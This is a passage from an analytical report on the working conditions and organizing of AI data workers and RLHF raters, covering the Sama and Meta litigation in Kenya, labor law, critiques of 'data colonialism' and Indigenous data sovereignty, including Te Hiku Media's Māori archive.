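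The answer key is a bigger problem. The researchers labeled the photographs using the rules they gave to the first group, so anyone who reasonably thought that a gentle ramp without a handrail was accessible was marked wrong. Laux and colleagues argue that a legal building standard should not depend on personal opinion, which is a fair defense for a task about building access. But most preference ratings have no such key, and paying people to match a client's hidden answers would encourage the guessing that Miceli and Posada describe.

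*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) examines slower and more personal ratings. The researchers asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts, in a task modeled on RLHF, and to say which parts of their identity or background had affected each judgment. They call this reflexive annotating. Workers also highlighted the words that had influenced them and wrote a short explanation, and five of them later gave interviews.

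The workers deliberated more slowly, considered other people's perspectives and sometimes changed their minds. Some felt emotionally exposed when explaining a judgment through their own lives. The task took an average of 32 minutes for only two rounds of rating, whereas the Brazilian workers Dias studied had about 90 seconds for each post. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that reflection improves ratings. It suggests that people can give a different kind of answer when they have time and are paid £9 an hour, and that a company would need to pay for many more hours to collect such answers at scale.

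Real preference data shows that it matters which raters a company includes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But raters can be inconsistent because they have no settled opinion or understand the question differently, so the result does not prove that bad working conditions were responsible.

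Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval, and they propose a way to test this. If they are right, the preference should grow as a rater reads more distressing material, and it should mainly affect prompts about subjects such as loss or loneliness. Ratings that stay stable over time, after researchers account for changes in the topics, the model and the rating guide, would weaken the hypothesis. They say they have no direct evidence of the effect, since most research on strain concerns content moderators. The best test would track what each rater had read and how the rater's choices changed, but only AI companies and their vendors hold the necessary records.

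A large workforce does not solve the problem, because many raters share the same employer, schedule and material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If shared conditions produced a correlation of 0.1 between raters' answers within each group, the workforce would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation would make the average lean harder to measure, but no larger. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

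### Bad data and bad work

The arguments above are an instrumental version of the labor critique, in which poor working conditions are objectionable because they may make the model worse. In the intrinsic version, these conditions are objectionable even if every rating is perfect.

The instrumental argument for better working conditions is more likely to persuade a laboratory, because it appeals to something the laboratory already wants. Laux and colleagues frame their experiment this way, asking whether AI developers have an incentive to improve working conditions. But a company that strictly followed their results would rewrite its instructions and leave wages alone, since clear rules raised accuracy more than five times as much as the bonus and cost less. If closer surveillance of workers also improved accuracy, the instrumental argument would support that.

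Better pay might not reduce guessing. A well-paid worker who can lose their account at any moment risks more by disagreeing with the client than a poorly paid one. If fear is what distorts ratings, secure contracts and a fair way to appeal should help more than higher pay. Some vendors already offer part of this. The vendor Translated, one of two that supplied ratings for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, lets its workers appeal against bad reviews and talk to a human representative. It would be useful to know whether its workers disagree with clients more often.

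Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the intrinsic case in *Discipline and Label*. They argue that data work, though it looks like a voluntary exchange, is "a relationship of domination and exploitation", because people who need money for basic necessities have little power to refuse it. One objection is that many workers are glad to have the job. Before Nati started as an annotator at Alamo, she and her mother had both been out of work. She told Miceli and Posada that she now had "a desk, a future". Other workers there were proud to have left cleaning or construction.

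Alamo's hiring policy makes this case harder to judge. The firm recruits in poor neighborhoods, and one of its managers said it prefers not to hire candidates who could find an opportunity elsewhere. The firm regards this as helping those who need it most, but the policy also gives it a workforce that can't easily leave. Both can be true, so the disagreement is about whether a job that improves someone's life can still exploit them. Under the intrinsic critique, it can, if the buyer could afford better terms and relies on the worker's lack of alternatives. Many people outside AI also find that view right, and it doesn't depend on the results of experiments on accuracy.

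Under the instrumental critique, alignment researchers should treat working conditions as a variable in their experiments, and better evidence could refute this critique. According to the intrinsic critique, researchers have the same obligations as any other buyer of labor, whether or not their models improve.

### Does AI feedback solve the problem?

Using a model to rate answers removes pressures that might lead a worker to guess, such as needing to pay rent or fearing the loss of an account. But the model can still pass on old distortions, because it learned its preferences from human text and often from earlier human ratings. Using one model for all the ratings also removes variety among raters. If half of a human workforce shares a bias, the other half can partly offset it, whereas a single model's bias affects every comparison.

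Much then depends on the written principles, and therefore on whoever writes them. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that Anthropic asked the judging model which reply was "less harmful", so a harmful reply could win if the alternative was worse. A worker might have objected that both replies were bad, but a model that has to choose one cannot object unless the developer adds that option.

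Companies also still collect human ratings, as Project Lily shows, and use some of them to check the judging model. Each of these ratings matters more when there are fewer overall. If the raters are guessing what the client wants, a judging model that makes the same guesses will appear accurate.

It is also becoming harder to tell human feedback from AI feedback. Both vendors behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* tried to stop workers from using language models to do their ratings. Quotas and low rates increase the temptation to do this, so a company might pay for human judgment and unknowingly receive a chatbot's. ChatGPT also sometimes asks its users to choose between two answers, and their choices probably help train later reward models. Users have little reason to guess what OpenAI wants because their income does not depend on the choice, but OpenAI does not pay them for making it.

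## How have data workers organized, and have they gained a say over training?

Data workers have organized through tools for reviewing clients, unions, associations and lawsuits. Most want better pay and care, such as counseling and wages for time spent waiting. Many also want companies to recognize their organizations and bargain with them. A smaller number want influence over training, such as a say in what a rating guide rewards or whether a project should go ahead. So far they have won some improvements in pay and care, very little bargaining and almost no influence over training.

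Workers' influence over training matters most for alignment research, but they may need job security and an organization's support before they can safely criticize a rating guide.

### Turkopticon and the search raters

In the late 2000s, the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman launched Turkopticon, an early attempt to help online pieceworkers act together. It was a browser extension for Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients could reject finished work without paying for it. Workers used the extension to score clients on pay, fairness, speed of payment and communication, and to avoid those with bad scores. In 2014, workers on the platform used a site called Dynamo to write guidelines on fair treatment for academic clients. Both tools helped workers seek better pay, but neither obliged Amazon to negotiate, and clients still designed the tasks alone.

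The Alphabet Workers Union, which formed in 2021 and admits contractors as well as Google's own staff, supported American raters of Google's search results. The raise that Appen's raters won in 2023 is one of the clearest gains in pay that data workers have made, but it came without a bargaining agreement that could have protected their jobs when Google dropped Appen a year later. American law generally requires an employer to bargain only with a union that most employees in a workplace have chosen. It excludes independent contractors, and many raters are contractors.

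### Meta and Sama in Kenya

The best-known legal dispute over data work began with an attempt to form a union in Nairobi. Sama recruited Daniel Motaung from South Africa in 2019 to moderate Facebook posts. According to legal filings described in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, Sama's advertisements used job titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing content. Motaung was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. Sama fired him soon after he tried to organize his colleagues. The company said he had bullied and coerced them.

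Motaung and the other early claimants moderated social media rather than rating chatbot answers. Their case still matters for AI raters because it tests whether a client shares responsibility for workers it employs only through an intermediary.

In May 2022, Motaung petitioned Nairobi's Employment and Labour Relations Court for compensation, protection for unions, an independent human rights audit of Sama's office, and the same pay scale and health care for outsourced moderators as for Meta's employees. None of these requests concerned who should write the moderation rules. Meta replied that it had never employed him and that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. His lawyers argued that Sama acted as Meta's agent because the moderators worked in Facebook's systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movements.

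Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators in January 2023 and closed its moderation business in Nairobi. Former moderators filed a second petition in March, calling the dismissals a punishment for organizing. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they also alleged that Meta had told Majorel, the outsourcing company that took over the work, not to hire anyone from Sama. The court temporarily suspended the dismissals. Meta and the moderators agreed to mediation in August, but the mediation did not end the case.

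In May 2023, while the second case was under way, more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed the African Content Moderators Union. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them. The new union could speak for moderators, but forming a union does not by itself make an employer or its clients bargain.

The labor court ruled in 2023 that it could hear both cases against Meta, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals. These rulings are the moderators' most important legal victory so far. They established that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, but did not decide whether their allegations were true. In February 2026, the labor court postponed a further ruling.

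By then, Sama had moved from moderation to labeling data for AI. A report that the AI Incident Database dates to February 27, 2026 revealed that Sama's workers were reviewing footage from Meta's camera glasses. The workers said they had seen bank cards, nudity, sex and people using the bathroom, and that some people in the footage did not know the glasses were recording them. The Swedish newspapers Göteborgs-Posten and Svenska Dagbladet investigated with the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, according to HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026). On March 31, Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed an investigation.

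Meta paused the work and then ended the contract. On April 16, Sama gave notice of layoffs affecting 1,108 staff, AP (2026) reported. Sama had tried to persuade Meta to reconsider, according to The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026). A Kenyan workers' organization alleged that Meta left because workers spoke out. Meta had not directly addressed the accusation when WeeTracker published *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*. The timing is consistent with the allegation, but also with Meta trying to distance itself from a privacy scandal.

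Also in April, allAfrica reported that the labor court had "ruled in favour of" 187 former moderators. The order it described only required Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for cross-examination about a sworn statement she had made for the company. The order moved the case forward but did not decide whether Meta or Sama had broken the law.

On November 9, TIME (2026) reported that Sama was going into liquidation and linked this to the lawsuits. The lawsuits are probably not the only cause, since seven months earlier Sama had lost the client behind more than 1,000 of its jobs.

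The liquidation makes the jurisdiction ruling more important because a company in liquidation may have little money left to pay the $1.6 billion the moderators are seeking. Any compensation could therefore depend on whether the court holds Meta responsible. Thirty former moderators have brought a further claim for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November, the rights group The Oversight Lab called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

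### Better conditions without a union agreement

Sama improved some everyday conditions during these years, partly through an outside assessment. The company invited Fairwork to inspect its East African offices in 2023, and Fairwork initially gave it no points out of ten. Sama then changed or promised to change 24 policies and practices, and its score rose to five.

In its follow-up assessment of Sama, Fairwork (2025) could not confirm that the company had kept seven of those promises, and lowered its score to three. In response, Sama agreed to pay for compulsory meetings, wellness sessions and time spent correcting earlier work. It also raised its minimum salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month, which Fairwork still considered less than a living wage for someone with dependents.

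These were real gains in pay and care, but Sama received no points for worker representation. It also refused Fairwork access to its offices and did not approve a company-wide survey, so Fairwork relied partly on interviews with 32 workers it found through unions, researchers and social media. Publicity from the lawsuits may have encouraged Sama to seek a good score, so the gains cannot be credited to the assessment alone. A company can also close or withdraw voluntary concessions later.

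### Kenya's labelers and Germany's works councils

Kenyan workers launched the Data Labelers Association in 2025, partly because they had seen what colleagues in Germany had achieved. Kinyua told the AI Now Institute that a German works council's visit to Kenya had encouraged her and her colleagues to start their own organization. *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*, published by the Berlin organization SUPERRR Lab, describes a meeting that the lab held with Kenya's Siasa Place. Moderators and works council members from Germany, founders of the African Content Moderators Union, and Kenyan data labelers drew up joint demands there for technology companies and policymakers.

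In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them in their workplace. The employer needs the council's agreement on matters such as shift schedules, monitoring software and health protection. Workers have formed councils at TikTok and at the German operations of the outsourcing companies Majorel and Telus. These councils have stronger bargaining rights than an association that a company can ignore. But unions, rather than councils, normally negotiate wages, and a council has no comparable veto over what a company trains its models to do. German law also does not extend these rights to a supplier's office in Nairobi.

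The association's immediate demands are better pay, mental health care and benefits, and an end to harsh secrecy agreements, 404 Media reported. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labeling pornography before starting a second job sending sexual messages under various personas. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. In February 2026, the association held one of its largest events at the Nairobi Arboretum, where it signed up new members.

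Kinyua also wants governments to recognize data labeling as an occupation. She says discussions of platform workers are usually about drivers and couriers, and that labelers had nobody to complain to when a month's pay did not arrive. As a tactic, she prefers to name the companies that benefit from the work, because they dislike bad publicity and the law has not held them accountable.

Kinyua's experience shows why data workers need basic information before they can influence training. She once labeled street scenes for self-driving cars and assumed that the pictures came from the United States. On her first trip to Berlin, she recognized the yellow buses and trams from the pictures, she said in the interview *Versteckte Kosten von KI*. She still wanted to know whether German carmakers were outsourcing work to Kenya. A labeler who doesn't know where a car will drive can hardly judge whether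 its training data leaves out a hazard.

### Workers as researchers

The Data Workers' Inquiry gives data workers control over research about their jobs. Milagros Miceli leads the project, which launched in July 2024 with support from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Workers investigate their own workplaces, help interpret the findings, and publish them as reports, documentaries, animations or zines. For the project, Asia wrote about his work on sex chatbots. Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile, described how filming her household chores to train robots affected her.

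These workers have a say over research on AI but not over how companies train it. The project has also helped people organize. Its team joined the regular meetings of a group of Kenyan organizers before the group launched, and the organizers say these conversations shaped their thinking. They also thank the lawyer Mercy Mutemi for teaching them about their rights.

DAIR and SUPERRR Lab are trying to connect such groups through Data Workers United, which launched in late November 2026 with data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Kenya and the United States. More than 100 people attended the online launch. The founders plan to spend two years building a network, training workers and supporting them in labor disputes, and hope to hold a global congress in autumn 2027.

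Data Workers United gets its money from The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, a philanthropic organization in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. The grants can pay for organizers before there are enough members to support them, but Data Workers United will need other funding if the grants stop. Workers at the launch mostly spoke about visibility and recognition. The organization could eventually help workers bargain across borders, though it is too new to have done so.

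### Why organizing is difficult

Secrecy makes it hard for data workers even to find each other. Many sign agreements that stop them from discussing tasks outside the platform, and clients often conceal their identities with project nicknames. Dias found a Telus project called "Spoofy Doo" that offered Egyptians $50 to record videos resembling security camera footage but did not name the buyer. At the launch of Data Workers United, one person asked how to organize when no community exists yet. An experienced worker from Venezuela advised them to start by talking to others and collecting information.

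Subcontracting creates a different problem, because the company that pays the workers may not control the budget. To grant a raise that a union demands, an intermediary must either accept a smaller profit or persuade its client to pay more, and the client can instead move the work to another firm. Appen's American raters and Sama's Kenyan staff both lost work when a large client left, whatever the client's reason.

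Workers who rate answers from home also have little power to disrupt production. Scale AI's Outlier platform uses more than 900,000 freelancers, according to the data protection group Noyb. If a few hundred stopped work, the company could probably offer their tasks to others. Office workers can talk during breaks and refuse work together, but they may have more to lose. Some of the moderators suing Meta were migrants who risked having to leave Kenya if they lost their jobs, and leaving would have made it harder to pursue their case.

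The Kenyan government wants outsourcing companies to create jobs and has taken their complaints seriously. Tech workers said in a court petition that the president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They also said technology companies had threatened to withdraw investments unless the bill passed. Thirty-five workers challenged the proposal, partly because they believed the Senate had denied them a chance to comment.

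Kinyua describes the measure as a ban on suing large technology companies in Kenya, which would leave workers able to sue only intermediaries. She says it has passed, but Fairwork's assessment of Sama, published in December 2025, still calls it a draft before Parliament. If her description is right and the measure takes effect, future workers could lose the access to court that the moderators won in 2024.

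### What labor law could change

The European Union's Platform Work Directive could remove some of these obstacles for raters in Europe. It treats someone as an employee if a platform controls how they work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact each other, which could help people who don't share an office. Member states have until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

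The directive covers platform work performed in the EU, including online work, even if the platform is based elsewhere. A rater in Lisbon could benefit, but a rater in Kenya doing the same task for the same company would not. The directive should improve job security and make bargaining easier, but it does not give workers a say in a client's rating guide.

Kenyan workers have sought a global standard through the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency where governments, employers and workers negotiate labor rules. Before the ILO's conference in June 2026, a coalition that included the Data Labelers Association published 11 demands for a binding convention on platform work. HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026) lists six of them, including employee status, pay for all hours worked and safeguards against unfair account closures.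 The coalition also wanted courts in the worker's country to hear disputes, and extra pay for workers when companies use their data to train AI.

None of those six demands would let workers influence what a model learns. The protections they cover would depend on national governments, because an ILO convention binds only countries that ratify it. Kenya's coalition recognized this and petitioned its own government to support workers rather than the platforms.

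Workers can also use data protection law, which does not require them to prove they are employees. Noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI in Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to AFP's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. Noyb alleges that Outlier makes workers verify their identity repeatedly with face recordings and identity documents, and lets companies such as TikTok and Facebook track them. Success could protect workers' privacy without improving their pay. The research for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* showed that the right to request personal data can also help workers identify hidden clients.

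### Who has had a say?

Google DeepMind's staff have tried more directly to control how their company uses its AI. According to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), UK employees voted to unionize in May 2026 because they opposed supplying AI for military use. They were concerned with how customers use the technology, not how raters score its answers. Their demand is still closer to influence over training than a demand for higher pay would be, because it concerns the purpose of their work.

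Data workers often cannot make that kind of objection. Dias describes how Appen's workers in Africa unknowingly helped a secret US military unit, Big Safari, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed in February 2026. They could not refuse the work on principle if nobody had told them it was military. DeepMind's employees, by contrast, knew who owned their technology, could contact each other and had skills that Google would find harder to replace.

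Even these advantages do not guarantee influence. Emily Mazo, who studies technology workers at Columbia University, told Bansal that employees who protested over social issues in the 2010s had mostly faced retaliation or been ignored. A vote to unionize is only a first step toward changing Google's contracts. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and member of the Alphabet Workers Union, said workers needed an understanding on job security before they could make "more powerful demands".

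Meta's employees won a small change to how the company collects data from them. In 2026, Meta started recording their mouse movements, keystrokes and other computer use to train AI. After more than 1,600 people signed a petition against it, Meta said employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. This gave them some control over what entered the training data, but not over whether Meta collected it. Some employees also had to join an AI team where, they said, they would label data themselves.

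The closest example of what Kinyua wants is a colleague's job at an organization called Tech for Animals. People there explain the whole process to him, tell him what the AI is for and include him in decisions. This made him realize how badly his previous employers had treated him. This is a secondhand account of one person's job, so it is weak evidence that a company with thousands of raters would do the same. Kinyua believes companies hiring "masses of people" care only about getting the work done.

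## Is "data colonialism" an accurate description of how AI firms obtain data?

"Data colonialism" fits well when an AI company takes recordings or writing from a people whose land and language colonial rulers had already attacked, but less well when it copies the public web, because much of that text comes from people in colonizing countries.

Media and communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias gave "data colonialism" its best-known meaning in *Data colonialism* (2018). *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) describes a related term, "digital colonialism", as covering hardware and internet connections as well as data. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) uses "AI colonialism" for colonial injustices that continue in the building and use of AI.

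### Couldry and Mejias's argument

Couldry and Mejias (2019) say in *Making data colonialism liveable* that they mean "colonialism" literally. They define it by its long-run effects. It dispossessed people of resources, made this seem normal, and so supplied capitalism with what it needed to grow. They argue that companies now do the same to human life by recording it.

Couldry and Mejias's first premise is that companies treat data as free for the taking. They reject the slogan that data is the new oil because data, unlike oil, exists only after somebody has set up a way to record people. Calling data a natural resource hides the decision to record them, and legal thinking that treats data as ownerless helps to justify taking it.

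Companies also reorganize social life so that there is more to record. Couldry and Mejias call the resulting arrangements between people and institutions "data relations". Someone who messages friends through an app supplies data without separately deciding to. Couldry and Mejias expect such arrangements to become as ordinary as working for a wage.

The gains go to what they call the social quantification sector, which includes device makers such as Apple, platforms such as Facebook and WeChat, and data brokers such as Acxiom, as well as Netflix, Airbnb and companies that collect data on their own operations. These companies make up a large part of the economy, so they are "a few" only compared with the billions of people whose lives supply the data.

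Finally, an ideology makes the taking look reasonable. European colonizers appealed to the superior rationality of the West, and Couldry and Mejias think companies now appeal to the superior knowledge that large datasets provide. Similarly, Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, told the AI Now Institute that AI companies present themselves as a "good empire" on a civilizing mission, and say they must control AI before a "bad actor" does. Companies benefit from this story, but the danger of a bad actor controlling AI could still be real.

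Couldry and Mejias wrote before ChatGPT, and their point about data relations fits some kinds of AI data better than others. It fits users' chats with ChatGPT, since a request for help with a letter can also supply training material. It also fits workers who film their household chores for robot developers, although they are paid. It hardly fits a novelist whose book ends up in a pretraining collection, because she wrote it for readers and the AI company did not need to reorganize her life to get it.

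### Colonialism without conquest

In *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, Mejias (2019) asked whether the comparison was too far-fetched, given how violent European colonialism was. He answered that he and Couldry compare colonialism's function, which was to dispossess, rather than its form or content. Some contributors to the chapter *Critiques of Data Colonialism* (Brevini, Fubara-Manuel and colleagues, 2024) reject the concept. They want researchers to study colonization as a tangible system of oppression that existed long before digital platforms and left its own violent data legacy.

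Defining colonialism by its function does not answer the objections to the term, because the definition covers too much. English landowners enclosed commons that villagers had used for centuries, and Parliament made it legal. Enclosure dispossessed people, came to seem normal and helped farming become a capitalist business, but few would call it colonialism, since no foreign power ruled the villagers. It also casts doubt on Couldry and Mejias's claim that only the beginnings of colonialism offer a precedent for today's changes, because copying the public web resembles enclosure at least as closely.

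Couldry and Mejias have a better argument that other terms leave something out. They say that describing the problem as a bad form of capitalism implies that it is limited to a few rogue companies and that reform could correct it, whereas data collection is now part of ordinary business. Couldry and Mejias (2022) add that capitalism itself grew out of colonial history. That history helps explain who has bargaining power today, but it does not make every new taking of data colonial.

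### Decolonial accounts of AI

Other writers largely avoid the conquest objection by using "coloniality", the sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They have to show that colonial history still affects who gains and who loses from AI, but not that AI companies behave like conquerors.

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) describes three such patterns. Algorithmic oppression means automated decisions that reinforce old hierarchies, exploitation means profiting unfairly from people such as low-paid labelers, and dispossession means rules that move power and assets from a majority to a minority. This framework covers much more than data collection. One example is "ethics dumping", in which organizations test systems in countries with weaker protections. The paper says Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's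 in 2017, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. That order fits Nigeria, but Kenya's vote came after the 2016 US election.

They also point out that many data labelers live in former colonies. On its own this is weak evidence, because most poor countries are former colonies and a company looking only for low wages would hire in the same places. Mohamed and colleagues cite research that ties present inequality to colonial activity, which would explain why wages are low there. That research doesn't settle how much the company is to blame.

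Mohamed and his two colleagues address alignment researchers directly, and two of the three worked at DeepMind. Technical safety research looks for gaps between what people want a system to do and what it does. Mohamed and colleagues ask whose wishes count as "what people want", and call for discussions of social safety alongside technical safety. They also want researchers to learn from people with less power, which they call reverse tutelage. In their example, users affected by a tool for scoring toxic language exposed its limitations, and later releases improved. This request is modest and concerns a system's outputs more than the source of its data.

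In *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, Muldoon and Wu (2023) start much earlier in production, tracing a "colonial supply chain of AI" from minerals and energy through data work to finished models and electronic waste. Africa supplies 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, and they report that rising demand has led to water pollution in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A theory about data leaves out these physical harms. But the same minerals go into phones and ordinary computers, so AI accounts for only part of the damage.

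Muldoon and Wu also take up the scholar Mumford's criticism that Couldry and Mejias pay too little attention to Europe's belief that its own knowledge was universal. Muldoon and Wu think this belief survives in the idea that AI is objective. An alignment researcher who agreed with them would have to ask whether a principle that looks universal came from one tradition, and would also have to count the harms of mining and data work even if the model behaved perfectly.

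Of these critiques, *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) focuses most on alignment and least on how companies obtain data. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, compares the providers of closed models to metropoles, the ruling centers of empires, because the providers decide what is right and wrong and businesses that build on their models cannot change it. He calls this moral absolutism. He also objects that companies teach values only as explicit instructions, whereas Hindu traditions often teach them through stories. He borrows the Hindu idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, which holds that right conduct depends on context. For example, a soldier can believe in not harming others and still fight.

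Varshney wants developers to be free to retune a model to local norms, using values from the communities where it will operate. The values should not have to be expressed as commandments, and the method should be cheap enough for those communities to use. He suggests small sets of additional weights that people could share and combine. Jacaranda Health, a health organization in East Africa, has already adapted Meta's Llama 2 with 322 million tokens (words or word fragments) of Swahili.

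The Swahili model shows that local adaptation is practical. Jacaranda could retune Llama 2 because Meta had released it, but releasing a model gives no say to the people whose text was used to train it. Release also lets other users remove safeguards. Varshney cites a 2023 argument that open models add negligible risk, and says that dismantling "paternalistic" objections to open release is itself decolonial. The 2023 argument is about much weaker models than today's, and calling it decolonial to dismantle the objections does not show that the danger is small. Varshney also discloses that IBM belongs to an alliance that promotes open models.

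### Web text and a Māori archive

Two cases show where the colonial comparison holds. In the first, a company copies text from the public web for pretraining. The second involves Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit radio station in New Zealand that broadcasts in te reo Māori. According to Hao, colonial policies almost wiped out the language, and the station's archive preserves it as elders spoke it before colonial rule distorted it. The station built a speech recognition tool to transcribe the recordings, consulted its community throughout, and decided never to give the data to large technology companies. In the table's hypothetical version of this case, a foreign company copied the archive anyway.

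| Feature of colonialism | Public web text | The Māori archive, if copied |
|---|---|---|
| Taking without permission | Usually | Yes, against a stated refusal |
| Earlier dispossession of the same people | For some writers | Yes, of both land and language |
| Gains go to outsiders | In part, since many writers live in the companies' own countries | Mostly |
| People lose the resource | They keep the text but lose control of copies | They keep the recordings but lose exclusive control |
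| Conquest or violence | No | Not in the copying, but in the history that made the recordings rare |

A serious objection to the colonial comparison for web text is that copying a writer's essay doesn't deprive her of it, as taking a colony's silver did. She loses the power to refuse, and perhaps some income if people ask a chatbot instead of visiting her website, but those are smaller losses than land. The objection is weaker for Te Hiku's archive, because much of the archive's value comes from its rarity. A company with a copy could sell transcription to Māori schools before the station's own tool was ready, and the station could no longer bargain by withholding the recordings. Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run Te Hiku, make the same comparison with land: "They took our land and then tried to sell it back to us."

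Collecting text from the web also reverses a familiar colonial pattern, in which the people who gave up the most received the least. English speakers supply much of the text, and chatbots tend to work best in English. Varshney cites research finding that the moral judgments of multilingual models followed the languages and cultures with the most data. Companies have taken less from speakers of small languages, who get worse models. The obvious remedy is for companies to collect more of their speech, which is what Te Hiku feared.

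Some people agree to share their data and benefit from doing so. Hao describes governments that advertise their countries as "data rich" in the hope of gaining influence. She sympathizes, because colonialism left them with little else to offer. Their consent may not be fully free, but a critic who ignored it would deny them the authority over data that decolonial writers want them to have. Some Māori learners might also welcome a free tool from a large company. They would benefit, but that would not settle who can make decisions about the archive, which is a matter for Indigenous data governance.

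Couldry and Mejias doubt that consent can work at all for data about individuals, because companies combine datasets to infer things that nobody agreed to reveal. They overstate how much the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, relies on consent. The law also accepts other grounds, such as a company's "legitimate interests", though these leave individuals with even less control. Couldry and Mejias also discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Julie Cohen to limit the combining of datasets. A strict version could rule out pretraining, which depends on combining as much text as possible.

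### Chinese companies and local elites

Couldry and Mejias apply their data colonialism thesis to China as well as Europe and North America, and include Alibaba and Baidu in their social quantification sector. A theory about Western empire has trouble explaining such companies, but Couldry and Mejias can include them because they give up the usual geography. In a passage that Muldoon and Wu quote, they write that divisions between North and South or East and West "no longer matter in the same way". *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* objects, with particular reference to China, that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as a fixed essence and overlook its material history.

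Muldoon and Wu keep colonialism's geography, so their account has the opposite problem of being too narrow. They describe value flowing from poorer countries to Western companies, but one of their examples of environmental damage is toxic waste from a mining district in China, which has powerful technology companies of its own. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, notes that some observers regard China's digital investment abroad as neocolonial and others as an alternative to Western domination. A theory broad enough to include every company has little left that is specifically colonial, while a narrower one can explain why some peoples lose repeatedly but leaves out much of the data that AI companies use.

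The colonial label can also make governments look better than they are. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows, and Mohamed and colleagues treat this as a sign that the declaration did not represent those countries' interests. They may be right, but a government that keeps data within its borders can use it against its own citizens, and the same paper lists India's biometric identity system among its human rights concerns. Varshney warns that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify anti-Muslim vigilantism and laws.

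Mohamed and colleagues themselves caution against dividing the world into the powerful and the oppressed. Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, apply this warning to alignment. A highly paid technology worker and an insecure content moderator in the same country may experience AI very differently, so a model trained on that country's "values" could miss the moderator's entirely. Zhang and Lu would give more say to the people most exposed to harm. This proposal suits data workers better than the Māori archive, where the claim belongs to a people, regardless of how exposed each member is to harm.

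### Without the colonial label

"Exploitation" and "unjust enrichment" are simpler terms for much of what these writers object to. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which covers the treatment of low-paid labelers without reference to empire. Unjust enrichment is the legal idea that a person who gains at another's expense without a good legal reason should give the gain back. It covers most of the complaint about web text, that companies copied other people's work without asking and made money from it. The companies would dispute that they lacked a legal reason, but a court could decide that question.

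Couldry and Mejias could reply that compensation leaves the system of data relations in place. This is a reasonable worry about chatbots, since a company could pay users for their chats and still design the product to collect as much data as possible. But a critic can object to that design as manipulative or too hard to refuse.

Several of their claims therefore hold even if the label "data colonialism" is rejected. Data becomes available because somebody decides to record or copy it, individuals can rarely refuse in practice, and a few companies gain the most. Alignment researchers could investigate these claims by finding out whose text a model was trained on and whether those people could realistically have refused.

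In the Māori case, the simpler terms make the copying of an archive sound like a new dispute between two parties, when the speakers' families had already lost land and nearly lost their language. They also imply that the right payment would resolve the dispute. Te Hiku wanted its community to keep control of the recordings, and a company that copied them and then paid generously would still have taken that control away.

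## How can Indigenous data sovereignty apply to language model training?

Indigenous data sovereignty is easiest to apply when a community collects its own data and trains its own model, as Te Hiku Media did for Māori speech. It can also apply to an outside company's model if the company accepts the community's terms before training starts. The community has little control once a company has copied the data and published a model.

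### The CARE principles

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are the best-known statement of what Indigenous data sovereignty requires. Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in 2018, and Carroll, Garba and colleagues first formally published them in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020).

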